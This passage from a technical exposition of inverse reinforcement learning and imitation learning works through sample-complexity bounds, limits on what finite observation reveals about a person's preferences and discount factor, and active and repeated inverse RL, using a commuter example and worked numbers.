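Under Abbeel and Ng's assumptions about the weights and features, the best and worst possible rewards in a single step differ by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ in total. The formula's bound on the loss falls to 10 at about 192 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the bound is uninformative because every policy satisfies it.

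The loss shrinks with the square root of $m$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. As a share of the largest possible loss, it is $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, and the bound depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ only through this share. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum therefore takes 19,200 demonstrations at any discount factor $\gamma$, although each one has to be longer when $\gamma$ is higher.

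### Why one demonstration could still work

In the simulator, Abbeel and Ng worked from a single two-minute drive for each of five styles, and the machine imitated them all. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of demonstrations that is always sufficient, though easier cases can need far fewer.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a feature's total jumps between 0 and 10 from one demonstration to the next. Real driving is often much steadier. The driver who ignored other cars spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane, so any stretch of that recording gives the same totals for the lane features. Suppose each of the 15 totals varied between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance between $\hat\mu_E$ and $\mu_E$ would then be $\sqrt{15/m}$, which falls to the required 0.5 at 60 demonstrations. (This is a typical error,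 not one that holds 95% of the time, so the comparison with 19,200 is only rough.)

A long drive also contains more evidence than the bound accounts for. With $\gamma = 0.9$, almost all of a discounted total comes from the first 44 steps, and a drive of 1,200 steps contains 27 such stretches. If the driver behaves similarly throughout, a machine can average over all of them. Traffic carries over from one stretch to the next, so the stretches are not independent and provide less evidence than 27 separate demonstrations. Averaging also fails for tasks whose later stages differ from the start, such as a trip that ends with parking.

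The test was lenient too, since judging a driving style by eye does not require any particular $\varepsilon$.

A single trip is least reliable for rare events. If a cyclist appears in one trip out of a hundred, one recorded trip will probably contain no cyclist, and it takes 299 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With only one demonstration, a machine also can't measure how much the human's trips vary.

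### Removing a factor of k

The bound above grows slightly faster than the number of features. Syed and Schapire improved this to $\log k$, and the reason is easy to see in the derivation. Abbeel and Ng measured the error in $\hat\mu_E$ by its length, which is how the $\sqrt{k}$ came in. But they had already assumed that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in the human's estimated value is a weighted sum of the errors in the features, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It is then enough for each feature to be within $\varepsilon/2$, and the same steps give

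$$m \geq \frac{2}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

In the example, this is about 1,280 demonstrations instead of 19,200. The reduction comes from the analysis, so it applies to both the 2004 algorithm and the later game-based one.

| Demonstrations | Guaranteed limit on loss, first analysis | Guaranteed limit on loss, sharper analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 13 | none | 9.9 |
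| 192 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,280 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 19,200 | 1.0 | 0.26 |

With the sharper analysis, extra features require few additional demonstrations. Doubling the number of features from 15 to 30 raises the requirement from about 1,280 demonstrations to about 1,420. A designer who is unsure whether the human cares about cyclists is therefore better off adding a feature for them than leaving it out.

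Both formulas require far more demonstrations than the 2004 grid experiment needed. With 64 features, the first formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to keep the loss to at most a tenth of the maximum, and the second requires about 1,570. In the experiment, a few were enough to come close to the expert's performance.

### Copying the human directly

A machine that copies actions needs no features and no model of the environment, but it has to see the human in most of the states that matter. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out the price for tasks that last a fixed number of steps $L$. A machine that copies the human wherever it can loses, on average, at most about

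$$\frac{|S|\,L^2 \log m}{m}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. This holds even if the human chooses at random among her actions.

We can derive these terms as follows if the human always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose she is in a certain state at a certain step with probability $p$. All $m$ demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability $(1-p)^m$, so the chance that a new trip reaches it then and the machine has no record of it is $p(1-p)^m$, which is below $1/m$ for every $p$. Summing over all $|S|$ states and $L$ steps, the machine has at most a $|S|L/m$ chance of reaching a state it has no record of at that step. It may then go wrong for the rest of the task and lose up to $L$ in reward, so its expected loss is at most $|S|L^2/m$.

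Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better without a model of the environment. For every method, there is some environment in which it loses at least on the order of $|S|L^2/m$, even if the human never randomises. This limit holds even if the machine can practise in the environment and ask the human what to do in the states it reaches.

A model of the environment helps with long tasks, because a machine that has one can work out which actions lead from an unfamiliar state back to states where it has seen the human act. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, show that for a human who doesn't randomise, the loss then falls to the order of $|S|L^{3/2}/m$. With 100 states, 20 steps and a target loss of 1, the number of demonstrations needed drops from the order of 40,000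 to the order of 9,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of order $L^{3/2}/m$ for tasks with three or more states, so the power of $L$ can't be reduced further in general.

That lower bound allows for a human who acts badly. If the machine can assume she acts optimally, it can sometimes learn much faster. For tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, Rajaraman and colleagues found a method whose loss is of order $1/m$, with no dependence on $L$. Without the assumption, no method can guarantee a loss as low as $\sqrt{L}/m$ with high probability. These tasks are much simpler than driving, but the result proves that knowing the human acts optimally can replace some of the data.

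Both results shrink in proportion to $1/m$, while the loss from feature matching shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{m}$. With enough demonstrations, direct copying therefore has the smaller loss, but the number needed can be very large. The 2004 grid has 16,384 cells. If we treat it as a 100-step task, $|S|L^2/m$ drops below the largest possible loss only after about 1.6 million demonstrations.

Assumptions about the reward can also replace assumptions about the human's policy when the task has only one step. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers a machine that learns to answer questions from examples of good answers. A question may have many correct answers, and the demonstrator may choose among them in a complicated way that doesn't affect their quality. Methods that try to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible can fail here. The paper proposes a method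 that assumes only that the true rule for which answers are correct is on a limited list of candidates. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from a thousand candidate rules to a million only doubles that number.

### What it costs to recover the reward

Ng and Russell's condition for a reward to fit compares the action the human took with the ones she didn't. To use it, the machine must know where those other actions lead. If the commuter never takes the back road, no number of recorded mornings will show where it goes. The machine has to learn this from a map or a simulator, or by trying the road. Papers on recovering rewards mostly count such trials, which readers can easily mistake for demonstrations.

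Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the human's optimal policy as given. Their machine estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then looks for a reward under which that policy is optimal in the real environment, not just in the estimated one. They assume that some reward makes the human's action better than every alternative in every state by at least a margin $\Delta$, when the absolute values of the rewards add up to 1. A number of samples of order

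$$\frac{|S|^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log(|S||A|)$$

is then enough, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. If the margin is zero, no finite number is enough, because the smallest error in the estimated probabilities can make the human's action look worse than another. Even when the method succeeds, it finds one reward that fits, which need not be the human's own.

Two years later they proved a lower bound in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021). They construct a family of problems with two actions, in which the action the human takes has the same effects in every problem and only the effects of the other action vary. Watching the human therefore would not help a machine identify the right problem. It learns only from steps in which somebody takes the action she avoids. A machine that has seen fewer than about $|S|\log|S|$ steps will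 fail to identify the right problem at least half the time.

Published papers sometimes confuse these units. Metelli and colleagues describe this lower bound as a number of trajectories, but in the proof it is the length of one trajectory, measured in steps.

The upper and lower bounds are very far apart. One of Komanduru and Honorio's test problems has seven states, seven actions, a discount factor of 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032. For a 5% chance of failure, their upper bound is more than 200 million samples, and a version of the lower bound for small margins is about 370. In their simulations, every method they tried succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, and improved only well above it. The upper bound is therefore of little use for planning, although the lower bound is informative.

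Recovering the whole feasible reward set costs still more. Metelli and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, let the machine name any state, action and step, and receive a sample of where that action leads. They require every reward in the true set to lie within $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the estimated set, and the other way round, for every state, action and step. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, any method needs at least the order of

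$$\frac{L^2\,|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}\left(|S| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

queries, and sampling everything equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Their main result assumes that the machine already knows the human's policy, so all of these queries go towards learning the environment.

On the 2004 grid, with its four actions, $|S|^2|A|$ alone is about a billion. Junca and Leiva conclude that learning the set is infeasible when there are many states. Learning the set does give the machine a guarantee that covers every reward the human might have. Planning with an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of her reward loses at most $2L\varepsilon$, so keeping the loss below 1 over 20 steps requires rewards accurate to 0.025.

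| Aim | Analysis | What the bound counts | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match performance, given a model | Abbeel and Ng | Human demonstrations | $k \log k$ |
| The same | Syed and Schapire | Human demonstrations | $\log k$ |
| Copy actions without a model | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 | Human demonstrations | $\lvert S\rvert L^2$ |
| Copy actions, given a model | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2021 | Human demonstrations | $\lvert S\rvert L^{3/2}$ |
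| Find one reward that fits | Komanduru and Honorio, 2019 | Environment samples | $\lvert S\rvert^2 \log(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert)$ |
| Find all rewards that fit | Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Environment samples | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert L^2$ |

### Flawless and noisy humans

Learning the human's policy can take very few queries if she never makes a mistake. Metelli and colleagues point out in an appendix that when such a human always does the same thing in the same state, one query per state reveals her whole policy.

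A machine that only receives demonstrations can't choose which states it sees. If each demonstration started in a random one of the hundred states and lasted a single step, it would take about 519 demonstrations on average to see them all. Longer demonstrations show more states, but only those that the human's choices lead to. For example, a good driver never shows how to get out of a ditch, but the machine won't need to know this as long as it drives as well as she does on the same roads.

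The machine needs more demonstrations if the demonstrator alternates between equally good actions, because it has to observe every action she takes. If she takes one of them on a tenth of her visits to a state, the machine needs 29 visits for a 95% chance of observing it at least once. Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows without limit as her rarest optimal action becomes rarer.

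With a human who makes mistakes, one visit no longer reveals an optimal action, and the machine has to count. Suppose a state has two actions and she takes the better one with probability $p$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the action that she takes most often in $n$ visits is the wrong one with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. For a Boltzmann-rational human whose better action is worth 1 more than the other, the visits that guarantee a 95% chance of being right are:

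- 8 at $\beta = 3$
- 29 at $\beta = 1$
- about 2,400 at $\beta = 0.1$

These numbers are for one state. Identifying the better action in every state at once takes somewhat more visits to each. When the two actions differ in value by a small amount $d$, the number of visits needed is roughly $8\log(1/\delta)/(\beta d)^2$. Close decisions are therefore the hardest to learn, but choosing the wrong action in one loses only $d$ in value each time.

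More demonstrations can make a machine's inferences worse if it wrongly assumes that the human never makes mistakes, because a single mistake is enough to mislead it. If the human makes a mistake in one demonstration in twenty, there is a 95% chance that 59 demonstrations include at least one mistake. Ten demonstrations may include none, so this machine could do better with ten than with a thousand.

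The machine needs extra demonstrations from a human who makes mistakes only to find out what she would have done without them. Matching her performance, mistakes included, takes no more demonstrations than usual, because neither the bound for feature matching nor the 2020 bound for direct copying assumes a skilled human.

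## What does a fixed period of observation leave unknown about a person?

Once the learning phase has ended, we can ask what the machine's record could not have revealed about the human, however carefully the machine analysed it. That depends on how long the observation lasted, and the literature uses one word, "horizon", for three different lengths:

- the number of choices that the machine observes, $mL$ in total
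- the length $L$ of each demonstration
- how far ahead the human plans, which the discount factor $\gamma$ describes

For four working weeks of the commuter's mornings, the first two numbers are 20 and 5. We can't tell from either number whether she is thinking about today's traffic or next year's promotion.

### Counting the types that a record can separate

Suppose first that the commuter never makes a mistake and that each type makes one definite choice in each situation. If there are $n$ actions to choose from, there are at most $n^{mL}$ possible records of $mL$ choices. The machine cannot distinguish types that would produce the same record, so it can sort all possible people into at most $n^{mL}$ classes. With two routes and 20 mornings, that is $2^{20}$, or just over a million.

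Watching a person choose between two options on 20 mornings can separate close to a million classes of possible preferences only if she faces 20 different situations. If she faces the same decision every morning, she makes the same choice each time, so 20 mornings separate only two classes, the same number as one morning. Three different mornings, such as one with fog, one with a passenger and one with an early meeting, could together separate eight.

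By the same count, separating $K$ types takes at least $\log K / \log n$ choices, where $n$ is the number of actions available. For a thousand types and two actions, the minimum is ten choices. Reaching it would require every situation to split the remaining types in half, and a machine that only watches cannot arrange such situations.

### Types that differ by degrees

A commuter who makes mistakes gives only statistical evidence of her type. Suppose she is so unreliable that type 1 takes the quick route on 60% of mornings and type 2 on 40%. This is Boltzmann choice with $\beta$ at about 0.41. The machine starts with even odds and picks the type that makes the record more probable, which here means going by the route she took more often. Let $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$ be the probabilities of a record $x$ of $N$ trips under the two types. The machine's chance of picking the wrong type is then

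$$\frac12 \sum_x \min\big(P_1(x), P_2(x)\big) \;\leq\; \frac12 \sum_x \sqrt{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)} \;=\; \frac12\left(2\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^N \approx \frac12 \times 0.98^N$$

The inequality holds because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. The trips are independent, so the sum splits into a product with one factor per trip. The resulting Chernoff bound guarantees an error of at most 5% after 113 trips.

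The exact error is the binomial probability that she takes the wrong route more often than the right one, plus half the probability of a tie.

| Trips observed | Chernoff limit on the error | Exact error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% |
| 67 | 13% | 4.8% |
| 113 | 5.0% | 1.6% |

With 65 trips the exact error is still 5.1%, so 67 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality would require 150 trips. After four working weeks, the machine would still pick the wrong type almost one time in five. But if a wrong type means a loss of 1 for her every morning, those weeks of observation reduce her expected loss from 0.5 a morning to 0.19.

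The number of trips needed depends heavily on how much the two types differ. By the same bound, the machine needs about 1,800 trips, or more than seven years of working days, to tell a commuter who takes the quick route 60% of the time from one who takes it 55% of the time. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. When there are many types, the time the machine has to watch therefore depends on the most similar pairs.

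If two types of people choose each route as often as each other, the factor for each trip is exactly 1. The limit on the error then stays at one half however many trips the machine observes, and its odds between the two types don't change.

### Types that part company later

Two types of person can act alike throughout the learning phase and still want different things. Suppose the machine observes the commuter only in July. One type of commuter likes the quick route in all weather, and another fears ice and values the quick route at 0 when it snows. Both types behave identically in July, so even a thousand July mornings would not change the relative odds the machine assigns to the two types.

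The difference can also depend only on the date. For any period of observation, we can describe a type who takes the quick route on every morning of it and the scenic route from the next morning on. She may have a daughter who starts at a school on the scenic route in September. Her goals never change, because her rule for September was in place all along and the date is simply part of the state. (People whose goals do change as they learn are a separate difficulty.)

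Watching for longer rules out the types of people who would have switched sooner, but it can't rule out those who would switch the day after the observation ends. Suppose a commuter who has not yet switched has a known 1% chance of switching each morning. After 20 mornings without a switch, she still has a 1% chance of switching on the next morning and an 18% chance of switching within the next 20. Doubling the period of observation would leave both figures the same. Information from outside the record, such as a school calendar, could change them.

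### Demonstrations that stop too early

The second kind of limit comes from the length of each demonstration. For rewards no larger than 1, we can find the length needed by setting the earlier limit on everything after step $L$, $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$, equal to the loss $\varepsilon$ that we are prepared to ignore:

$$L = \log_\gamma\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big) = \frac{\log\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log \gamma}$$

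For $\varepsilon = 1$, this length is about 22 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 458 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Part of the difference arises because an error of 1 is a stricter standard for the more patient person, whose largest possible total is 100 rather than 10. If we instead ignore a tenth of each person's largest possible total, the lengths are about 22 and 229 steps.

More demonstrations cannot make up for short ones. At $\gamma = 0.99$, as much as 90% of the discounted total can come after the tenth step, so ten thousand demonstrations of ten steps each may give a machine an excellent estimate of only a small part of that total. When the machine can watch only a fixed number of steps, longer demonstrations mean fewer of them. A thousand steps are enough for 45 demonstrations of 22 steps, but for only two of 458 steps.

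This limit applies to methods that add up features along a demonstration, such as Abbeel and Ng's. Bayesian inference can use a recording that breaks off, because it evaluates each action by $Q^*$, which includes expected future reward. Given a map of the roads, it can treat the commuter's turn towards the motorway as evidence about where she is going, even if the recording stops before she arrives. But it still has no evidence from states that she reaches only after the recording stops, so if every recording ends five minutes from home, none of them shows how she parks.

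### Tasks with a known end

A machine can learn more about a person's preferences when the task ends after a fixed number of steps and the person knows it. In an endless task, choice frequencies leave one number undetermined for each state, because a choice may be attractive in itself or for what it leads to. On the last step of a finite task, a choice can lead to little else, so its frequency mainly reflects how attractive it is in itself.

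Suppose the commuter who chooses each evening between home and the office has two choices left and doesn't care where she ends up afterwards. She is entropy-regularised with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the machine has data from many people of her type doing the same task. On the last evening, they choose the office 73% of the time, whether they are at home or at the office. The log-odds of choosing the office are 1, so the immediate reward for choosing the office is 1 higher than for choosing home.

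On the evening before the last, those at home choose the office 87% of the time, a log-odds of 1.9. The immediate rewards are the same as on the last evening, when the log-odds are 1, so the extra 0.9 must come from the future. It equals $\gamma$ times the advantage of being at the office on the last evening, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ that advantage is 1. Since the last evening's odds are the same in both places, each choice must have a reward 1 higher at the office than at home. This determines all four rewards up to a constant.

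Cao and colleagues prove a general version, which extends an earlier result by Kim and colleagues to environments with random outcomes. It has several conditions:

- The reward must be the same at every step. If it can vary with time, the old ambiguity returns in full, with a free number for every state at every step before the end.
- The machine must know what the human thinks each final state is worth. In the example, suppose that ending at the office is actually worth 1 more to her than ending at home. The same frequencies would then mean that each choice has a reward 2 higher at the office, and that choosing the office has an immediate advantage of only 0.1.
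- The human must be able to reach every state by the time of the last choice. Cao and colleagues call this full access.
- Different sequences of actions must divide her time among the states in sufficiently different ways. Formally, the vectors of expected discounted time in each state must include as many linearly independent ones as there are states, a property called full action rank.

If a delivery driver always alternates between the depot and a customer, no task is long enough to show how much she values the depot relative to the customers. Adding $c$ to the reward at the depot and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward at each customer leaves her choices unchanged, because she cannot visit one kind of place without then visiting the other. But if each action has only one possible outcome and a person can stay where she starts, the task only has to be one step longer than the number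 of steps needed to reach the farthest state. If the only states are home and office, one step apart, that means two steps.

A person's policy near the end of a finite task differs from her policy earlier, so the machine has to estimate her choice probabilities separately for each step. Cao and colleagues point out that this takes many recordings of the task, whereas one endless recording would be enough for an endless task. An observer can record a delivery round every day, but can record a commuter leaving her job only once.

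The recording can also end before the task does. If the machine stops watching on Friday and the commuter keeps going to work, her future is as long on Friday as it was on Monday. Friday's choices therefore don't provide the extra information that choices at the end of the task could about which part of a choice's appeal lies in the future.

### How far ahead the person plans

One person's behaviour in a single environment doesn't reveal their discount factor $\gamma$ if the task is endless and the reward may depend freely on states and actions. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy works for any value of $\gamma$, so a machine will find rewards that explain the commuter's behaviour perfectly whether it uses 0.5 or 0.99.

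Even when a person's reward is given, a machine may be unable to infer her discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* includes a small task in which a person can go straight to a goal worth 10, with a 95% chance of getting there on each attempt, or first take a detour to collect a smaller reward. One detour is worth 6 and works 90% of the time, and the other is worth 7 and works 60% of the time. When an attempt fails, she stays where she is and tries again. A person with a discount factor below about 0.43 goes straight to the goal, one between 0.43 and 0.88 takes the reliable detour, and one above 0.88 takes the unreliable detour. People with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.85 are behaviourally equivalent types here, so if they never make mistakes, no amount of observation can tell them apart.

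A machine can infer more from several people who have the same reward but different discount factors. Two people were not enough to identify the discount factors in this task. With three, the researchers searched a grid of discount factors in steps of 0.01 for this task and two others, and only the true ones fitted. Each extra person adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown for every state, so wrong discount factors soon lead to contradictions. However, the search used the people's exact policies, which a fixed number of demonstrations would not supply.

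The practical algorithms were less precise, and recovered the order of the discount factors better than their size. In the small task, the maximum-entropy version estimated true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. If we take $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a rough measure of how many steps ahead a person looks, the estimate for the person with a true value of 0.5 was 5.6 steps instead of 2. One reason is that the algorithm only has to match feature totals approximately, so more discount factors fit the demonstrations than under the exact equations.

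Even so, the learned rewards often worked well. The researchers changed the transition probabilities and the discount factor at random 100 times and measured the share of value lost by planning with the learned reward. A version based on linear programming lost at most 4% on average in each of the three tasks. The maximum-entropy version did as well in two of them but lost 21% in the small task, where it got the reward of the starting state wrong.

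### Planning less far ahead than the person does

A machine might imitate someone better by assuming that she plans less far ahead than she does. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) call the learner's discount factor the effective horizon. They treat it as a setting to tune, so the best value may not be a good estimate of the person's own discount factor.

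Xu and colleagues tested this on four kinds of grid. Two had 100 or 225 cells and a few goals, and two had 100 cells with rewards that depended on coloured objects. Each state offered nine actions, and moves went in a random direction 10% of the time. The simulated expert's true discount factor was 0.99. They ran an adapted form of Ng and Russell's linear programme on varying amounts of data and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. They also tested the maximum entropy method, with a true horizon of 20 steps.

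In all four tasks and at every amount of data, the best effective horizon was shorter than the true one. It was fairly long when data were very scarce, fell as the data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that looking ahead helps the learner generalize from a few observations to neighbouring states, but looking too far ahead lets it fit chance patterns in the data.

A machine can choose the effective horizon without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues tried 20 discount factors, learned a reward for each from 80% of the data, and kept the one that best predicted the other 20%. Over ten random environments for each task, this method did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than using the true discount factor.

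The theory behind this is weaker than the experiments. Xu and colleagues argue that a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies that could be optimal, and so less room for overfitting. But this depends on fixing in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. If the reward can be anything, then whatever policy a person follows, a reward of 0 for their chosen actions and −1 for all others makes that policy optimal at any discount factor. Their error bound is also inconsistent. In the main text it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observed state-action pairs, but in the appendix derivation it grows with $\sqrt{N}$.

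The experiments also differ from learning with a fixed set of demonstrations. For the maximum entropy method, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of steps the same. Shorter horizons therefore had more starting points, drawn at random from across the grid, and this better coverage may explain some of their advantage. For the linear programme, they set the transitions out of any state without a demonstration to zero, which could hurt long horizons more than short ones.

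The tests measured imitation in the same environment. If a reward is learned with a short horizon, some of what the person does for the sake of the future has to be explained as immediate enjoyment. A planner that uses this reward can then produce bad plans when the roads change.

### Learning types from earlier people

A short period of observation goes further if the machine already knows what kinds of people there are. In 2015, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a robot that learns a few types from earlier demonstrations and then works out which one a new partner belongs to. It proceeds as follows:

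1. People demonstrate the task as sequences of alternating human and robot actions, choosing the robot's actions as well as their own.
2. An algorithm sorts the sequences into clusters. It describes each cluster by the probability that one action follows another, assigns every sequence to the cluster that makes it most probable, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
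3. It chooses the number of clusters by adding more until another one no longer makes the clusters much tighter.
4. For each cluster, Abbeel and Ng's method finds a mixture of policies that matches the demonstrations. The robot keeps the reward behind the policy with the largest weight in the mixture.
5. With a new partner, the robot holds a probability for each type, updates it as they work, and plans for the expected reward under these probabilities.

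In an experiment with 30 people, participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used this method than when they had specified its actions by hand. Where people found the robot's actions hard to specify, the method also made teams more efficient. Participants also found the robot more responsive than one that followed a reward function written by an expert. All three differences had p-values below 0.01. These results concern how well people and the robot worked together, and don't show that the learned rewards were the participants' true ones. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover the reward that step 4 keeps.

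This approach needs less data because it only has to identify which of a fixed set of types each new person belongs to. If there are four types and people never make mistakes, two well-placed choices between two actions are enough to identify a person's type. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with cross-training, in which a person and a robot learn a shared plan together. Cross-training has no fixed list of models, but it needs a lot of data to learn a good model.

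Some methods assume that a few dominant strategies account for most demonstrations, though not necessarily all, which leaves open what happens to someone who follows none of them. Suppose a machine has models of two types of commuter, one who takes the quick route on 90% of mornings and one who takes it on 10%. A new commuter takes it on 60%, because she prefers the scenic route when she has time. Over 20 mornings she makes 12 quick trips and 8 scenic ones. Each quick trip multiplies the odds for the first type by 9, and each scenic trip divides them by 9, so odds that start even end at $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of the first type, even though she matches neither.

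The machine now gives almost all of its probability to a type that describes her badly, and it will treat her eight scenic mornings as mistakes. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the types on its list, so they only measure how well each type fits her choices compared with the others. More mornings like these would push the probability of that type even closer to 1.

A machine could detect that none of its types fits by calculating how improbable the record would be under the most probable type. A commuter of the first type would take the scenic route on eight or more of 20 mornings in only about one in 2,400 such periods. The check needs enough data, because a commuter of the first type would fairly often make a single scenic trip in three mornings, and that record would not suggest a poor fit.

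### When a mistaken type costs nothing

A machine loses nothing by mistaking one type for another if the policy it computes for the assumed type is also optimal for the true one. If it only has to choose between the commuter's two usual routes, all types fall into two classes by which route they prefer, except those that are indifferent.

In the task with the two detours, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.85 and the machine uses 0.5. The machine takes the reliable detour, as she would, so the wrong value does her no harm. If the chance of success on the other detour rises from 60% to 70%, she would switch to it, but the machine would still take the reliable one, and she would lose 0.30 out of a possible 14.56.

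Types that differ only slightly in the observed situations are hard to tell apart, but confusing them often causes little loss in those situations. The loss need not be small when types act alike only because the observations never included a situation that would separate them. The commuter who is frightened of ice loses 1 on every snowy morning when the machine treats her as someone who isn't, even though July's record fits both types perfectly. If it snows on ten working days a year, she loses 10 a year. If the machine drives her only in summer, she loses nothing from the same mistake.

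## Does it help if the machine chooses what it is shown?

The machine that watched the commuter only in July could not learn that she fears ice. If it could have put her in a driving simulator and chosen the weather, it might have learned this from a single snowy morning.

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the machine picks the starting state, task or environment for each human demonstration. It updates its beliefs after each one and picks again until it has used all $m$ demonstrations. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for this approach. Human time is scarce, and the risky situations in which a machine most needs to behave well may seldom turn up in ordinary records.

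### Expected information gain

The machine has to score each possible query before it sees the result. A common score is the expected information gain, which measures how much a demonstration $\tau$ should reduce the machine's uncertainty about the type $\theta$:

$$I(\tau; \theta) = H(\tau) - \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, H(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, measured in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the demonstration is to the machine now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the machine knew the human's type.

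Suppose the commuter is equally likely to be the type who likes the quick route in all weather or the type who fears ice. Both types value the scenic route at 1 and the quick route at 2, except that the type who fears ice values the quick route at 0 in snow. At $\beta = 1$, either type takes the quick route on 73% of July mornings. The entropy of that choice is 0.84 bits whether or not the machine knows her type, so a July query has an expected gain of zero. On a snowy morning, one type takes the quick route 73% of the time and the other 27%. The machine therefore predicts the quick route with 50% probability, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and the expected gain is $1 - 0.84 = 0.16$ bits. The gain would be 0.72 bits at $\beta = 3$, and a full bit, enough to identify her type, if she never made mistakes.

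A rule that uses only the first term can fail completely. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed such a rule in 2023, which selects demonstrations where the human's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a jail cell that nobody can leave. All actions in the cell are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational human picks among them at random, and the rule chose the jail every time. The jail's information gain is zero, because knowing the human's type would not make her choices there any easier to predict.

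### Demonstrations only after a surprise

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that acts for the same human in one task after another. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking the car. To this the human adds an unknown reward $\theta$ that stays the same across tasks, such as a penalty for blocking the neighbours' cars. The aim is to learn $\theta$ from as few demonstrations as possible.

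If the machine may design the tasks, it can find $\theta$ by binary search. It builds an environment with one reference place, where it fixes the reward at 0. At every other place the human either stays forever or moves to the reference place forever. Her own reward for each place lies between −1 and 1. If she stays at a place where the task adds nothing to her reward, her reward for that place is between 0 and 1. The machine then subtracts 0.5 from the reward there and observes her again. If she now leaves, her own reward is between 0 and 0.5. Each task halves the range for every place at once, so seven tasks determine each reward to within 0.01. Determining the rewards to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tasks, however many places there are.

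The number of places drops out because a "demonstration" here reveals how much time her policy spends in every state, so the machine searches all the places in parallel. A single recorded trip would show one decision. With a hundred places, seven rounds of single trips come to about 700. She must also weigh the invented points against her own concerns exactly. (An earlier proof by Amin and Singh avoids the points by changing only the environment.)

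Most machines have to take the tasks that life brings. In the second version of the problem, tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one, and the machine proposes a policy for each. The human demonstrates only if the proposal surprises her, which means that it loses more than $\varepsilon$ compared with what she would have done. Amin and colleagues measure this loss as a discounted average per step. Their algorithm works as follows:

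1. Keep an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward the human might have.
2. In each task, plan with the reward at its centre.
3. After a surprise, compare her policy with the machine's. Her true reward must favour hers, which places it on one side of a cut through the centre.
4. Discard the other side, draw the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, and continue.

With $d$ unknown numbers in the reward, each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a factor of $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, or about 15% when $d = 2$. Rewards very close to the true one always survive the cuts, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The number of surprises is therefore at most

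$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 48 surprises with two unknowns and about 2,400 with fifteen. There is also a proof that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ surprises. An unhelpful sequence of tasks can test one number at a time, which prevents the machine from searching for all the numbers in parallel, as it could when a few designed tasks were enough.

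The bound limits how many surprises there can be, but not when they happen. If the learning phase consists of the same trip every day, the machine learns how to make that trip from the first demonstration, then learns nothing more about $\theta$ because no further surprises occur. Any other surprises come in the deployment phase, when nobody is there to correct it. Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could surprise the human, the machine has found her reward to within $\varepsilon$, but a machine that doesn't choose the tasks cannot bring that about.

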